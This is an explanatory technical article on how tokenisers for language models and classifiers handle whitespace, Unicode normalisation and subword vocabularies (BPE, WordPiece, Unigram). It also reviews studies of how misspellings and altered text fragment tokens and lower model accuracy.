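Unlike with BERT, the developer who trains a SentencePiece tokeniser can choose other settings. SentencePiece stores them in the model file, so everyone who downloads the tokeniser gets the same behaviour. Kudo and Richardson wanted this because small differences in preparing text can noticeably change translation scores. But later users also inherit any loss of layout. In the forum thread *Tokenizer ignores repeated whitespaces*, a user of the language model T5 asked whether the missing spaces were a bug and was told that T5's tokeniser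 strips them by default.

By contrast, the training command in NVIDIA's documentation turns off normalisation, keeps extra spaces and allows tokens that consist only of spaces. It also makes the tokeniser write any character missing from the vocabulary as bytes instead of marking it "unknown".

### What NFKC merges

Unicode often has several ways to encode what readers see as the same text. The letter "é" can be one character, or an "e" followed by a separate accent mark. The two look identical on screen, but a program that compares their character codes finds no match. The standard form NFC joins such pairs into one character, and NFD splits them.

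NFKC does what NFC does and also replaces characters that Unicode classes as variants of others. Japanese text sometimes contains Latin letters as wide as Japanese characters, which NFKC turns into ordinary ones. It also turns ㍿, a single character for "corporation", into the four characters 株式会社. Hugging Face's *Normalizers* shows it replacing "ﬁ", a joined character common in typeset documents, with the two letters "f" and "i".

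After NFKC, "ﬁne" copied from a typeset page gets the same tokens as "fine" typed on a keyboard, so the classifier can use what it has already learned about the word. BERT's clean-up does not include NFKC, so it keeps the joined "ﬁ". Some developers also use NFKC as a defence against deliberately altered spellings.

However, some of the variants differ in meaning, and NFKC removes the difference. It replaces a raised 2 with an ordinary one, so 10², which is 100, becomes 102. Mathematicians may use a bold x and an italic x for different quantities, but NFKC turns the special Unicode characters for both into a plain x. This could matter for a classifier that sorts physics problems, though it hardly matters for restaurant reviews.

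NFKC also keeps the Latin, Cyrillic and Greek letters that look like "o" distinct, because they belong to different alphabets. It keeps tabs and line feeds too, which is why SentencePiece needs its extra rule to remove them. Kudo and Richardson add that their program implements only part of NFKC, and that results can vary with the version of Unicode.

### Tokenisers that keep everything

The tokeniser of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, works on bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text. An English letter takes up one byte, and other characters take up to four. The tokeniser represents each byte value with a visible character. The line feed, byte 10, becomes Ċ, so in an example from Hugging Face, "hello" and "world" on separate lines become "helloĊworld".

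OpenAI chose bytes mainly to avoid unknown characters. According to an estimate in its code comments, which appear in *Work on the BPE tokenizer (#3252)*, decent coverage of the Unicode characters in a large dataset would take about 5,000 of a typical vocabulary's 32,000 entries. With bytes, 256 basic entries cover every possible text.

The conversion is reversible, so different strings always give different lists of bytes. The two guest-house signs now differ in the position of Ċ, and a classifier can learn from that difference.

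RoBERTa and ModernBERT also have byte-level tokenisers, according to *Text transform functions fail due to bytelevel BPE from Roberta tokenizer* and zeromodels' *Run ModernBERT with Keras 3*. DeBERTa-v3, an encoder from Microsoft, has a tokeniser based on SentencePiece, according to Keras' *DebertaV3Tokenizer*. This tokeniser replaces line breaks, tabs and runs of spaces with one space. XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, also uses SentencePiece.

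| Model | Tokeniser | Line breaks | Repeated spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | WordPiece, after the clean-up | Lost | Lost |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Based on SentencePiece | Become spaces | Become one space |
| XLM-R | SentencePiece | Become spaces under the default settings | Become one space under the default settings |
| GPT-2 | Byte-level | Kept | Kept |
| RoBERTa | Byte-level | Kept | Kept |
| ModernBERT | Byte-level | Kept | Kept |

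Developers can check a particular model by printing its tokeniser's normalisation step, using a line of code shown in Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5*. This won't reveal changes made by programs that run earlier. For example, the developer who wrote the post about RoBERTa's tokeniser was using fastai, a training library, with a rule that removes "useless" spaces before the tokeniser runs, so even a byte-level tokeniser receives text without its original spacing.

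### Why designers discarded whitespace

According to Google's guide, BERT's clean-up made the model compatible with most existing English tokenisers. Many labelled datasets came with their words already separated, so a grammar dataset might contain "John Johanson 's house", with a space before the apostrophe. BERT's tokeniser gives the same tokens with or without that space, so researchers could use such datasets without first restoring the original text.

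The program that prepared BERT's training data also used line breaks to separate sentences and empty lines to separate documents. The team had already dropped lists and tables from Wikipedia, so little layout was left to preserve. Tokens for spaces would have used up some of the 512 positions with little benefit to the model.

Cutting text into words first also saved time. Kudo and Richardson measured how long an older program took to learn a subword vocabulary from 440,000 Japanese sentences. It took 528 seconds on the raw text and 57 on text already separated into words, plus about 25 to separate it. However, this step was not essential for quality. In English-to-Japanese translation, SentencePiece scored 21.6 without it and 20.9 with it on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

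For computer code, discarding whitespace was not an option. In the programming language Python, indentation determines which commands belong together:

```
if cold:              if cold:
    heat()                heat()
    alarm()           alarm()
```

BERT's tokeniser gives both programs the same tokens, although the one on the left sounds the alarm only when it is cold and the one on the right always sounds it. A classifier that had to find the faulty program could do no better than chance. The problem would be worse for a model that writes code, because it could not produce the line breaks and indentation that Python requires. An encoder that only assigns labels never has to turn its tokens back into text, so its designers could overlook the loss of layout more easily.

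ModernBERT was trained on 2 trillion tokens of English text and code, according to its model card on Hugging Face. A model trained on code needs a tokeniser that keeps indentation, and a classifier built on it can then also use line breaks in ordinary documents. Keeping whitespace makes the input longer. If every space in a deeply indented program took up its own token, the spaces could outnumber the words. This is one reason to allow single tokens that stand for a whole run of spaces.

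## How subword vocabularies are built and why classifiers use them

After the clean-up, the tokeniser divides the remaining text into entries from its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of whole words, it would often encounter words that weren't in it. Single characters would cover almost any text, but the token lists would be several times longer. Subword vocabularies are a compromise in which common words have their own entries and the tokeniser assembles rarer words from pieces.

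### Whole words and single characters

No list of words is complete, because people keep inventing names, joining words together and making spelling mistakes. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, counted 1.75 million different words in 100 million words of German text. Translation models of the time typically had room for 30,000 to 50,000. Even a list of all 1.75 million would have missed 1,079 words in a separate set of news articles.

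A model with a whole-word vocabulary replaces every word outside that vocabulary with the same "unknown" token. If a restaurant review describes the waiters as "unsnobbish" and the vocabulary lacks that word, the token doesn't indicate whether the description was praise or a complaint.

A longer list has limited benefit because the model has to learn each word's embedding from the places where the word occurs. In the German text, the 50,000th most common word occurred 60 times and the 500,000th only twice. Sennrich and colleagues compared a translation system that kept the words between those ranks whole with one that split them into pieces. The first did much worse as the words became rarer, then recovered beyond rank 500,000, where it also switched to pieces. The second was more stable.

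They also counted how long the German text became with different units:

| Unit | Tokens in the text | Different tokens | Unknown tokens in the news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 100 million | 1,750,000 | 1,079 |
| Parts of words, cut by hyphenation rules | 186 million | 404,000 | 230 |
| Pairs of characters | 306 million | 20,000 | 34 |
| Single characters | 550 million | 3,000 | 0 |
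| Subwords | 112 million | 63,000 | 0 |

Subwords and single characters both eliminated unknown words, but subwords made the token sequence only 12% longer, while single characters made it five and a half times as long.

### What length costs

Longer sequences take a transformer more computation because attention compares every token with every other. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens are about 75 English words, or roughly 1.3 tokens per word. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a range of 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens. Norvig's *English Letter Frequency Counts* found an average of 4.79 letters per word in 743 billion words from scanned books. A passage of 100 words is therefore about 130 subword tokens or 480 letters, and about 580 characters including spaces.

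The number of comparisons is the square of the length, so it rises from 16,900 for subwords to 336,400 for characters, about 20 times as many. The total cost rises less steeply, because part of the work grows only in proportion to length. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* separates the two parts. For n tokens with vectors of d numbers, making the queries, keys and values takes 3nd² multiplications. Comparing queries with keys and averaging the values takes another 2n²d. With d = 768, as in the base version of BERT, one layer of attention needs:

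| Text | Units | Comparisons | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words as subwords | 130 | 16,900 | 0.26 billion |
| 100 words as characters | 580 | 336,400 | 1.54 billion |
| 1,000 words as subwords | 1,300 | 1.69 million | 4.9 billion |
| 1,000 words as characters | 5,800 | 33.6 million | 61.9 billion |

Attention takes six times as much computation with characters as with subwords for the short passage, and nearly 13 times as much for the long one. Computation in the small network that follows attention also grows only in proportion to length, so the ratios for a whole layer are somewhat lower.

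Vaswani and colleagues argued in 2017 that an attention layer needs less computation than a recurrent one when the number of tokens in a text is smaller than the number of values in each token's vector. They noted that sentences split into subwords usually meet this condition.

Memory limits sequence length less than it used to. A simple implementation of self-attention stores a score for every pair of tokens, but *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory* (2021) describes a method that produces the same result without storing them all. Computing time still grows with the square of the sequence length.

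BERT's 512 positions are enough for about 390 words as subwords, but fewer than 90 as characters.

### Byte-pair encoding

Sennrich and colleagues built their subwords with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage had published in 1994 as a way to compress files. Training starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token.

Suppose a training text consists of "sun" six times, "sunny" four times, "run" three times and "funny" twice. The pair u-n occurs in all 15 words, so it is merged first.

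| Merge | Times the pair occurs | sun | sunny | run | funny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | s u n | s u n n y | r u n | f u n n y |
| 1. u + n | 15 | s un | s un n y | r un | f un n y |
| 2. s + un | 10 | sun | sun n y | r un | f un n y |
| 3. n + y | 6 | sun | sun ny | r un | f un ny |
| 4. sun + ny | 4 | sun | sunny | r un | f un ny |
| 5. r + un | 3 | sun | sunny | run | f un ny |

After five merges the vocabulary has 11 entries: the six letters, "un", "sun", "ny", "sunny" and "run". "Funny" was in the training text, but it was too rare to get an entry before merging stopped.

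To split a new word, the tokeniser starts from its letters and applies the same merges in the same order. "Runny" starts as r, u, n, n, y. Merge 1 turns it into r, un, n, y. Merge 2 doesn't apply, because there is no "s". Merge 3 gives r, un, ny, and merge 5 gives run, ny. Although "runny" wasn't in the tokeniser's training text, the model has been trained on other words that contain these two pieces.

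These pieces happen to make sense, but the program only counts letters, without using their meaning. Sennrich and colleagues' tokeniser divided the German word for "research institutes" into Forsch, ungsinstitu and ten, splitting both the word for "research" and the word for "institutes". Their system still translated it correctly.

The developer decides how many merges to make. The German subwords in the table above came from 59,500 merges. With more merges, more words get their own vocabulary entry, so texts are split into fewer tokens, but the model has more embeddings to learn. GPT-2 and Llama 3 also use BPE, but start from bytes instead of characters.

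### WordPiece

BERT's tokeniser uses WordPiece, which Google first developed for Japanese and Korean speech recognition. WordPiece training also joins pairs step by step, but it chooses the pair that makes the training text most probable, which isn't always the most frequent pair. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports good results with vocabularies of 8,000 to 32,000 pieces. In its sample sentence, "makers" and "width" are single pieces, while "feud" is split into "fe" and "ud".

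WordPiece also splits new words differently. It takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches the start of what remains, and so on, instead of replaying the merges. According to *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020), programs that divide Chinese text into words have used the same rule since the 1980s.

Hugging Face's code for BERT uses the example "unaffable". The tokeniser looks up the whole word, doesn't find it, and drops letters from the end until it reaches "un", which is in the vocabulary. It does the same with "affable", taking "aff" and leaving "able". BERT marks pieces that don't start a word with two hash signs, so the result is un, ##aff, ##able. The entry "able", used at the start of a word, has a different number and embedding from "##able".

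If no entry matches, the tokeniser discards the pieces already found and replaces the whole word with a single unknown token, UNK. It never goes back to try a shorter first piece. With a vocabulary of only "sun", "suns" and "##shine", it would start "sunshine" with "suns", find nothing for "hine", and return UNK, even though "sun" and "##shine" would have fitted.

This doesn't happen with ordinary English letters in BERT, because its vocabulary includes each letter both as a first piece and as a later one. The usual cause is a character missing from the vocabulary. Google's translation system kept only about 500 basic characters for Western languages and treated the rest as unknown. If a scanning error adds a missing character to the end of "delicious", and the clean-up doesn't separate it, the classifier loses the whole word. Byte-level tokenisers avoid this.

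### Unigram

Unigram, which Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, introduced, gives each subword a probability based on how common it is. The probability of a split is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

P(x₁, …, xₘ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₘ)

The tokeniser chooses the split with the highest probability. Suppose the vocabulary contains "run" and "un", each with probability 0.01, "ny" with 0.004, the letters r, u and y with 0.02 each, and n with 0.03. The three most likely ways to split "runny" are:

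| Split | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| run, ny | 0.01 × 0.004 | 0.00004 |
| run, n, y | 0.01 × 0.03 × 0.02 | 0.000006 |
| r, un, ny | 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.004 | 0.0000008 |

Every extra piece multiplies the result by a number below 1, so the tokeniser usually selects a few long pieces over many short ones. A word of n letters has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ splits, too many to check individually in a long text, so the tokeniser uses the Viterbi algorithm, which moves through the text from left to right and keeps only the best split up to each point.

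Unlike BPE, which adds subwords to its vocabulary, Unigram removes them. *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of tokenisation, describes how Unigram training starts with far more subwords than the developer wants, then repeatedly estimates their probabilities and removes the least useful ones. In Kudo's version, the program measures in each round how much less probable the training text would become without a given subword, and keeps, for example, the most useful 80%. Single characters always stay, so the tokeniser can still spell out a rare word.

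Kudo and Richardson's SentencePiece can train either a BPE or a Unigram vocabulary, so a developer can't tell from that name alone which algorithm a model uses. In Kudo's experiments, the two algorithms gave similar translation quality when each text was split into tokens in only one way.

A subword vocabulary usually allows many splits of the same text. Kudo lists five for "Hello World", including Hell/o/world and H/ello/world. The model receives a different sequence of numbers for each split, so it treats them as different inputs. A standard tokeniser always splits the same string the same way, so a model trained on its output gets little or no practice with the alternatives.

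### Why merges stop at spaces

Before counting pairs, the training program normally cuts the text into words, a step called pre-tokenisation, and it ignores any pair that crosses a cut. Sennrich and colleagues introduced this restriction for speed, because it lets the program work from a list of distinct words and their frequencies, as in the toy example, instead of rereading the whole text after every merge.

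As a result, the program can't create a token for "New York", however often the two words occur together. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and describes how the cuts vary between models. GPT-2's tokeniser always splits "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", while the tokeniser for BLOOM, a multilingual model, can keep it whole. GPT-4's tokeniser cuts long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so 1337 becomes 133 and 7. Some recent tokenisers allow merges across spaces, but most common ones don't.

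The tokeniser makes the same cuts when it splits a new text. If someone types "s u n" with spaces, or puts each letter on its own line, each letter is a separate word, and merges 1 and 2 of the toy example can't join them.

### One word, several tokens

GPT-2's tokeniser and many later ones keep spaces by attaching a single space to the word after it, because a separate token for every space would nearly double the number of tokens in an English text. The vocabulary therefore has separate entries for "red" with and without a space in front, and more for capitalised forms. In one OpenAI vocabulary, according to *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "world" after a space is number 1917 and "World" at the start of a sentence is 10343.

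In cl100k, a vocabulary that OpenAI released in 2022, the phrase "to be or not to be" contains two different tokens for "to", because only the second has a space before it. A word can have up to six forms: lower case, capitalised or all capitals, each with or without a space before it. Land and Meister (2026) found that cl100k stores 3,784 of the 10,000 most frequent English words as single tokens, with an average of 4.2 forms each.

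A word may split differently depending on whether a space comes before it. The word "together" is a single token after a space, but without one it becomes "to" and "gether". Land and Meister found 5,178 words in cl100k that are one token in one form and two or more in the other.

A line break can therefore change which token represents a word. In a sentence, "together" normally follows a space, and its token includes that space. At the start of a new line it follows a line feed, so the tokeniser uses the token without the space. For common words, both forms occur often enough in pretraining for the model to learn them. BERT doesn't have this problem because it discards spaces.

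Land and Meister also trained their own tokenisers for six languages. Entries that had a twin differing only by a leading space made up from 18% of the vocabulary in Russian to 39% in Korean, and about a quarter in English. They then replaced leading spaces with a separate marker for the edges of words, so that a word kept the same token wherever it stood. Small language models trained with this marker predicted English about 1% better and Russian up to 1.7% better, while Korean showed no reliable change. The duplicates may have made the English and Russian models' predictions worse, because the models learned each form only from its own occurrences. But the marker also indicated where words began and ended, and the experiment couldn't separate the two effects.

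### What subwords contribute

Models that work directly on bytes need no subword vocabulary, but they usually perform worse for the same amount of computation. Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026), in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, tried to find out why. They trained a decoder with 1.7 billion parameters to predict the next byte of English web text. They then trained versions that each imitated one effect of subwords while still working on bytes, and compared how well the models predicted text outside the training data. Most versions used the imitation for only the first 50,000 of 100,000 training steps, then continued as ordinary byte models.

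| Possible benefit of subwords | How the team imitated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model sees more text per training step | Combined every four bytes into one position | Large gain, which lasted after the change back |
| The end of a subword gives a clue to what follows | Marked the last byte of each subword | Large gain, but only while the marks were available |
| The start of a subword shows where a meaningful unit begins | Marked the first byte of each subword | Smaller gain, but some of it remained without the marks |
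| A large vocabulary adds parameters | Added 71 million parameters for short runs of bytes | Small gain |
| Positions count subwords, not bytes | Gave all the bytes of a subword the same position | Some gain, but only while the positions were available |
| Training measures the error per subword | Changed how training averaged the error | Almost no gain |
| The model predicts several bytes at once | Had the model predict the next subword | Worse than the ordinary byte model |

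Compression largely explains the first result. A subword token in their data covered 4.75 bytes on average, so a subword model processes far more text than a byte model does with the same number of tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues trained each of their models on about 100 billion tokens, which came to roughly 100 gigabytes of text for the byte model and 471 gigabytes for the model that used the tokeniser from Google's Gemma 2.

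Compression can't be the whole explanation, though. Gigant and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Schmidt and colleagues in which their tokeniser compressed text more than BPE but produced worse models. The lasting gain from marking where subwords start also suggests their boundaries carry useful information. In English, subwords often match meaningful parts of words, such as a stem or an ending.

The results may not carry over fully to classifiers. The end marks help a decoder because they give it information about text it can't yet attend to, for example that a space may come next. An encoder such as BERT can attend to the following text, so it would probably gain less from them. The study also used only English and tested one effect at a time, while in a real subword model the effects occur together.

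Developers who fine-tune a classifier rarely choose between these designs. A pretrained model has learned a separate embedding for each token number, so the classifier has to keep the model's tokeniser. A different tokeniser might assign 5223, the number for "hate", to another token.

### What the vocabulary records

All three algorithms choose their entries by frequency, directly or through probabilities, so a vocabulary reflects which strings were common in its training text. In the OpenAI vocabulary mentioned above, "trumpet" after a space is one token, while the rarer "flugelhorn" takes four ("fl", "ug", "el" and "horn"). Altıntaş and colleagues point out that even the typing error "teh" can get its own token if the training text comes from the web, where the error is common, but is unlikely to if the text comes from carefully edited books. The tokeniser of the language model T5 cannot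 represent a curly bracket, which makes it a poor fit for many programming languages.

Most words in the training text are spelled in the usual way, with their letters side by side. In the toy vocabulary, "sun" is one token, but the misspelling "snu" is three, because s-n and n-u never became merges. A misspelling could get its own entry if it became common enough, but a word with its letters spaced out or written down the page could not, because the program never counts pairs across a space or a line break. The tokeniser has to represent such a word with the entries for single letters, which the model has learned mostly from other uses, such as initials and abbreviations.

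## What happens when a familiar word is split in an unfamiliar way

Most people who see "doctro" in a message read it as a misspelling of "doctor". A tokeniser matches the characters it receives to entries in its vocabulary without correcting the spelling, so it usually splits "doctro" into parts of words. Researchers call it fragmentation when a word that normally takes up one or two tokens breaks into several smaller ones.

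### One word in four forms

Altıntaş and colleagues list how various tokenisers split "doctor" and "doctro". The table below shows the splits for two of these tokenisers, multilingual BERT's WordPiece and Llama 3.2's BPE. The splits in the last two rows follow from each tokeniser's rules for whitespace. A · stands for a space and ↵ for a line feed.

| Form of the word | Multilingual BERT | Tokens | Llama 3.2 | Tokens |
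|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | doctor | 1 | doctor | 1 |
| doctro | doc, ##tro | 2 | do, ct, ro | 3 |
| d o c t o r | d, o, c, t, o, r | 6 | d, ·o, ·c, ·t, ·o, ·r | 6 |
| One letter per line | d, o, c, t, o, r | 6 | d, ↵, o, ↵, c, ↵, t, ↵, o, ↵, r | 11 |

BERT's tokeniser discards whitespace, so it produces the same tokens for the last two forms. Llama's tokeniser keeps whitespace. It joins each space to the letter after it, so the spaces don't add tokens, but it never joins a line feed to a letter. A word of n letters written one letter per line therefore becomes n letters and n − 1 line feeds, or 2n − 1 tokens.

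This explains a count that Li and colleagues give for Llama 3.1. The word "vertical" is one token when written across the page and 15 when written down it, because its eight letters and the seven separators between them each take one token. The count can be higher in a real document if the column is indented, because each row then begins with a run of spaces that may add another token.

Some misspellings change the token sequence less. Most of the tokenisers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared split the old spelling "Japane" into "Jap" and "ane", but multilingual BERT's splits it into "Japan" and "##e", which keeps the usual token. ByT5, which works on bytes, represents "doctor" as six tokens, and in "doctro" only the last two swap places.

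### What the model has to work with

When the tokeniser splits "doctor" into pieces, the model does not use the vector it learned for the whole word. It starts from the vectors for "doc" and "##tor", or for six single letters, which it learned mostly from other words. The attention layers have to combine these into something similar to the whole-word vector before the model can relate the word to the rest of the sentence, and they can do this only if they were trained on such combinations.

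Li and colleagues looked for signs of this in Llama 3.1 8B, using the sentence "He appears miserable throughout as he swaggers through his scenes". With normal spelling, the model's attention weights strongly linked "miserable" to the label "negative". When they wrote "miserable" vertically, none of its pieces had a comparable link, and the model chose the wrong label. They found the same pattern in a second sentence, with a word that signals a toxic comment. Two examples from one model can't prove that the missing link caused the errors, but one would expect this pattern if the model had failed to reassemble the word.

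### Running out of room

Fragmentation also increases the number of tokens in a text. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, including CLS and SEP, so developers often truncate longer texts, keeping the beginning and dropping the rest.

Suppose a hotel review takes up 495 tokens and the classifier accepts at most 512. If the writer puts spaces between the letters of three ten-letter words that are normally one token each, the review grows by 27 tokens to 522. Truncation then removes the last ten tokens of the text. If these contain the guest's verdict, it can't affect the label.

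With words of average length, a text that is letter-spaced throughout reaches BERT's token limit after about 106 words instead of the usual 390 or so. ModernBERT's limit is 16 times as high, but its tokeniser keeps line feeds, so a text with one letter per line reaches it after about 850 words. Truncation doesn't affect short comments, so it can't explain why a model mislabels one.

### Wrong letters and missing words

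Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared the effects of wrong letters and missing words. They mainly studied nine sentence-embedding models, which turn each sentence into one vector so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. These models are encoders with 23 to 335 million parameters, about the size of a typical text classifier. They also tested 18 decoders with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families such as GPT-2, Llama and Qwen.

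The team altered 0 to 50% of the characters or words by replacing random characters, imitating keyboard slips or scanning errors (such as "m" for "rn"), or deleting whole words. They scored the embedding models on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity, measuring how well the similarities between the models' vectors still agreed with those ratings.

With 10% of words deleted, the nine models kept 87–89% of their original score. With 10% of characters replaced, they kept only 51–63%. Tao and colleagues describe the decline with a curve that, for these models, is very close to

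share of the score kept = e^(−kε),

where ε is the rate of damage and k is how quickly the model deteriorates. For deleted words, k was between 1.41 and 1.57 in all nine models. For replaced characters it ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. The models also did worse with wrong letters in a search task with damaged queries, where they kept 56–77% of their score with 10% of characters replaced and 92–97% with 10% of words deleted.

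To connect this with tokenisation, the team measured token-edit distance, the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one list into another. Deleting "doctor" from a sentence gives a distance of 1. Changing it to "doctro" gives 2 for multilingual BERT and 3 for Llama 3.2, and writing it down the page gives 11 for Llama 3.2. The next table gives the distances at a damage rate of 10%, divided by the length of the undamaged list.

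| Tokeniser | Words deleted | Characters replaced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| BPE (GPT-2) | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
| BPE (Qwen 2.5) | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
| BPE (Llama) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |

At higher rates of damage the ratio falls towards 4, so Tao and colleagues give an overall range of 4 to 10.

Part of this ratio arises because one rate applies to characters and the other to words. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of containing at least one wrong letter. Replacing 10% of characters therefore affects about four times as many words as deleting 10% of words. The difference per edit is smaller. Replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting one word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

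### Evidence that the tokeniser is responsible

Deleting words affected the nine models almost identically, but replacing characters affected them quite differently. The spread between models, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 2.2% for deleted words and 14.2% for replaced characters. Tao and colleagues attribute the larger spread to the tokenisers, because each vocabulary splits a misspelled word differently.

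If the tokeniser affects how a model responds to altered text, models with the same tokeniser should differ less. The spread for replaced characters was 5.6% among models with MiniLM's tokeniser and 8.6% among those with BERT's. But models that share a tokeniser often have similar designs too, which could also make them respond alike.

In another experiment, which used the same nine models throughout, the team replaced characters in blocks while keeping the total share of replaced characters constant. Longer blocks concentrate the damage in fewer words, so they cause less fragmentation. When block length increased from one character to 12, the token-edit distance fell from 0.73 to 0.36 per token, and the spread between the models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%.

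The most direct test used CANINE, an encoder whose tokens are single characters, so a wrong letter changes only one token. Tao and colleagues trained CANINE, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT as sentence-embedding models in the same way. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its original score, while the other three kept 49–55%. With words deleted, all four kept 85–90%, so CANINE's advantage did not extend to every kind of damaged text. Replacing characters still lowered CANINE's score by 30%, presumably because random replacements remove information whichever tokeniser is used.

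Tao and colleagues caution that token-edit distance is only part of the cause. When a word edit and a character edit changed the token list by the same amount, the word edit moved the sentence's vector about three times as far. A likely reason is that the pieces of a misspelled word still contain clues to the original, while a deleted "not" leaves none.

Training also affected how encoders responded to deleted words. The team tested eight encoders, including BERT, straight from pretraining, and their values of k ranged from 2.1 to 9.7. After identical training on sentence similarity, all eight values were between 1.41 and 1.57, though the encoders' responses to wrong letters still differed considerably. A classifier fine-tuned on labels is trained differently, so its losses could be larger or smaller than those of the embedding models.

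For the decoders, the team compared the probabilities for the next token after clean and damaged text, using a measure that is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when they don't overlap at all. With 10% of characters replaced, the largest models were among the least stable. The measure ranged from 0.24 for Llama 2 7B to 0.36 for the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5.

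### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokeniser

Existing models differ in size, design and training data as well as in their tokenisers. To isolate the tokeniser's effect, Altıntaş and colleagues trained the 14 decoders of their TokSuite collection with the same architecture, the same order of training documents, and the same starting embeddings for any tokens the models shared. Each decoder has about a billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The tokenisers came from existing models, including GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and multilingual BERT.

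The test consists of easy multiple-choice questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. Native speakers altered the questions in ways that changed the tokens but mostly preserved the meaning. The relative drop is (A − B) / A, where A is a model's accuracy on the original questions and B is its accuracy on the altered ones. A drop of 0.53 would take a model from 95% to about 45%. Guessing among four possible answers gives 25%, so a model that falls from 95% to guessing has a drop of 0.74.

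These are the results for English, with two of the models shown separately. XGLM's tokeniser applies NFKC normalisation.

| Change to the text | Average of 14 models | XGLM | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar mistakes | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Typing slips, scanning errors, missing spaces | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Formulas written in LaTeX, a typesetting language | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
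| Scientific notation and diagrams | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Styled Unicode letters | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| A space between letters | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| A hyphen between letters | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Ordinary mistakes reduce performance much less than changes in appearance do. Styled letters, such as circled or handwriting-style ones, have their own Unicode numbers, so most tokenisers break words written in them into rare tokens or bytes. XGLM's tokeniser first applies NFKC normalisation, which turns many of these characters back into plain letters and explains the model's small drop. NFKC doesn't help with every style, and XGLM had the largest drop of all, 0.87, on text made of upside-down letters.

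The results for ByT5 suggest that fragmentation doesn't fully explain these failures. ByT5 uses a byte-level tokeniser, which has no long tokens to break up, and it handled spelling mistakes well. Yet it did slightly worse than average when spaces separated the letters, even though the input still contained every byte of "doctor" in the right order. The model presumably failed because its training text contained few words written that way.

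A model can also fail when no word is split. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, six of the 14 models got it wrong. Both words are single tokens, and the models have a good vector for "weak", but it represents the wrong word.

TokenMonster had the smallest average drop across all languages and types of change, at 0.17 compared with an average of 0.24 for all 14 tokenisers. It has only 32,000 entries, and its developer trained it entirely on English. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it does well because it represents a word in fewer different ways. For example, it does not have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front. But the model that used it was the least accurate on the unaltered questions, at 76% compared with an average of 84%.

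### Formulas and diagrams

Small differences in notation had large effects in some of the technical questions. All 14 models correctly matched the unit m^3 with volume. When the team added the dollar signs that mark a formula in LaTeX, eight still got it right. When the team also put curly brackets around the 3, only two did.

Another question showed a molecule of methane drawn with keyboard characters:

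```
  H
  |
H-C-H
  |
  H
```

All the models recognised the formula CH4 as methane, but only those using the Llama 3.2 and GPT-2 tokenisers identified the drawing. The XGLM and multilingual BERT tokenisers had removed the spaces that lined up the upper and lower H with the C. GPT-4o's tokeniser kept the middle row together as H-C-H, but the model using it also failed. A single question is weak evidence about which tokeniser is best for diagrams, but the result suggests that keeping the characters intact is not enough if a model has been trained on few such drawings.

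### Larger models

Altıntaş and colleagues tested whether size helps by training models of three sizes with Llama 3.2's tokeniser. Accuracy on the original questions rose from 78% to 93% with size, but the average relative drop in accuracy on the altered questions changed little.

| Parameters | Average drop | Noise in English | Styled Unicode letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
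| 1 billion | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| 7 billion | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.60 |

The largest model performed much better on text with typing slips and similar noise, but no better on text with styled letters. The team also tested existing models trained on far more text and found only modest improvements. All the models the team trained are small by 2026 standards, and the results don't show how the strongest current systems would perform.

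### The same text with different tokens

Non-canonical tokenisation leaves every character in place but uses a split that the tokeniser would not normally choose, such as " c" and "at" for " cat". Researchers can use it to test how much harm comes from the tokens alone, which they can't do with a misspelling because it changes both the text and the tokens.

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such splits on three decoders trained to respond to requests (instruction tuning). They used 20 sets of tasks, including science questions, reading comprehension and school mathematics. In one version they randomly broke the usual tokens into smaller ones, and in another they gave the model one token per character. The table shows how much of their normal performance the models kept on average.

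| Model | Random split | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

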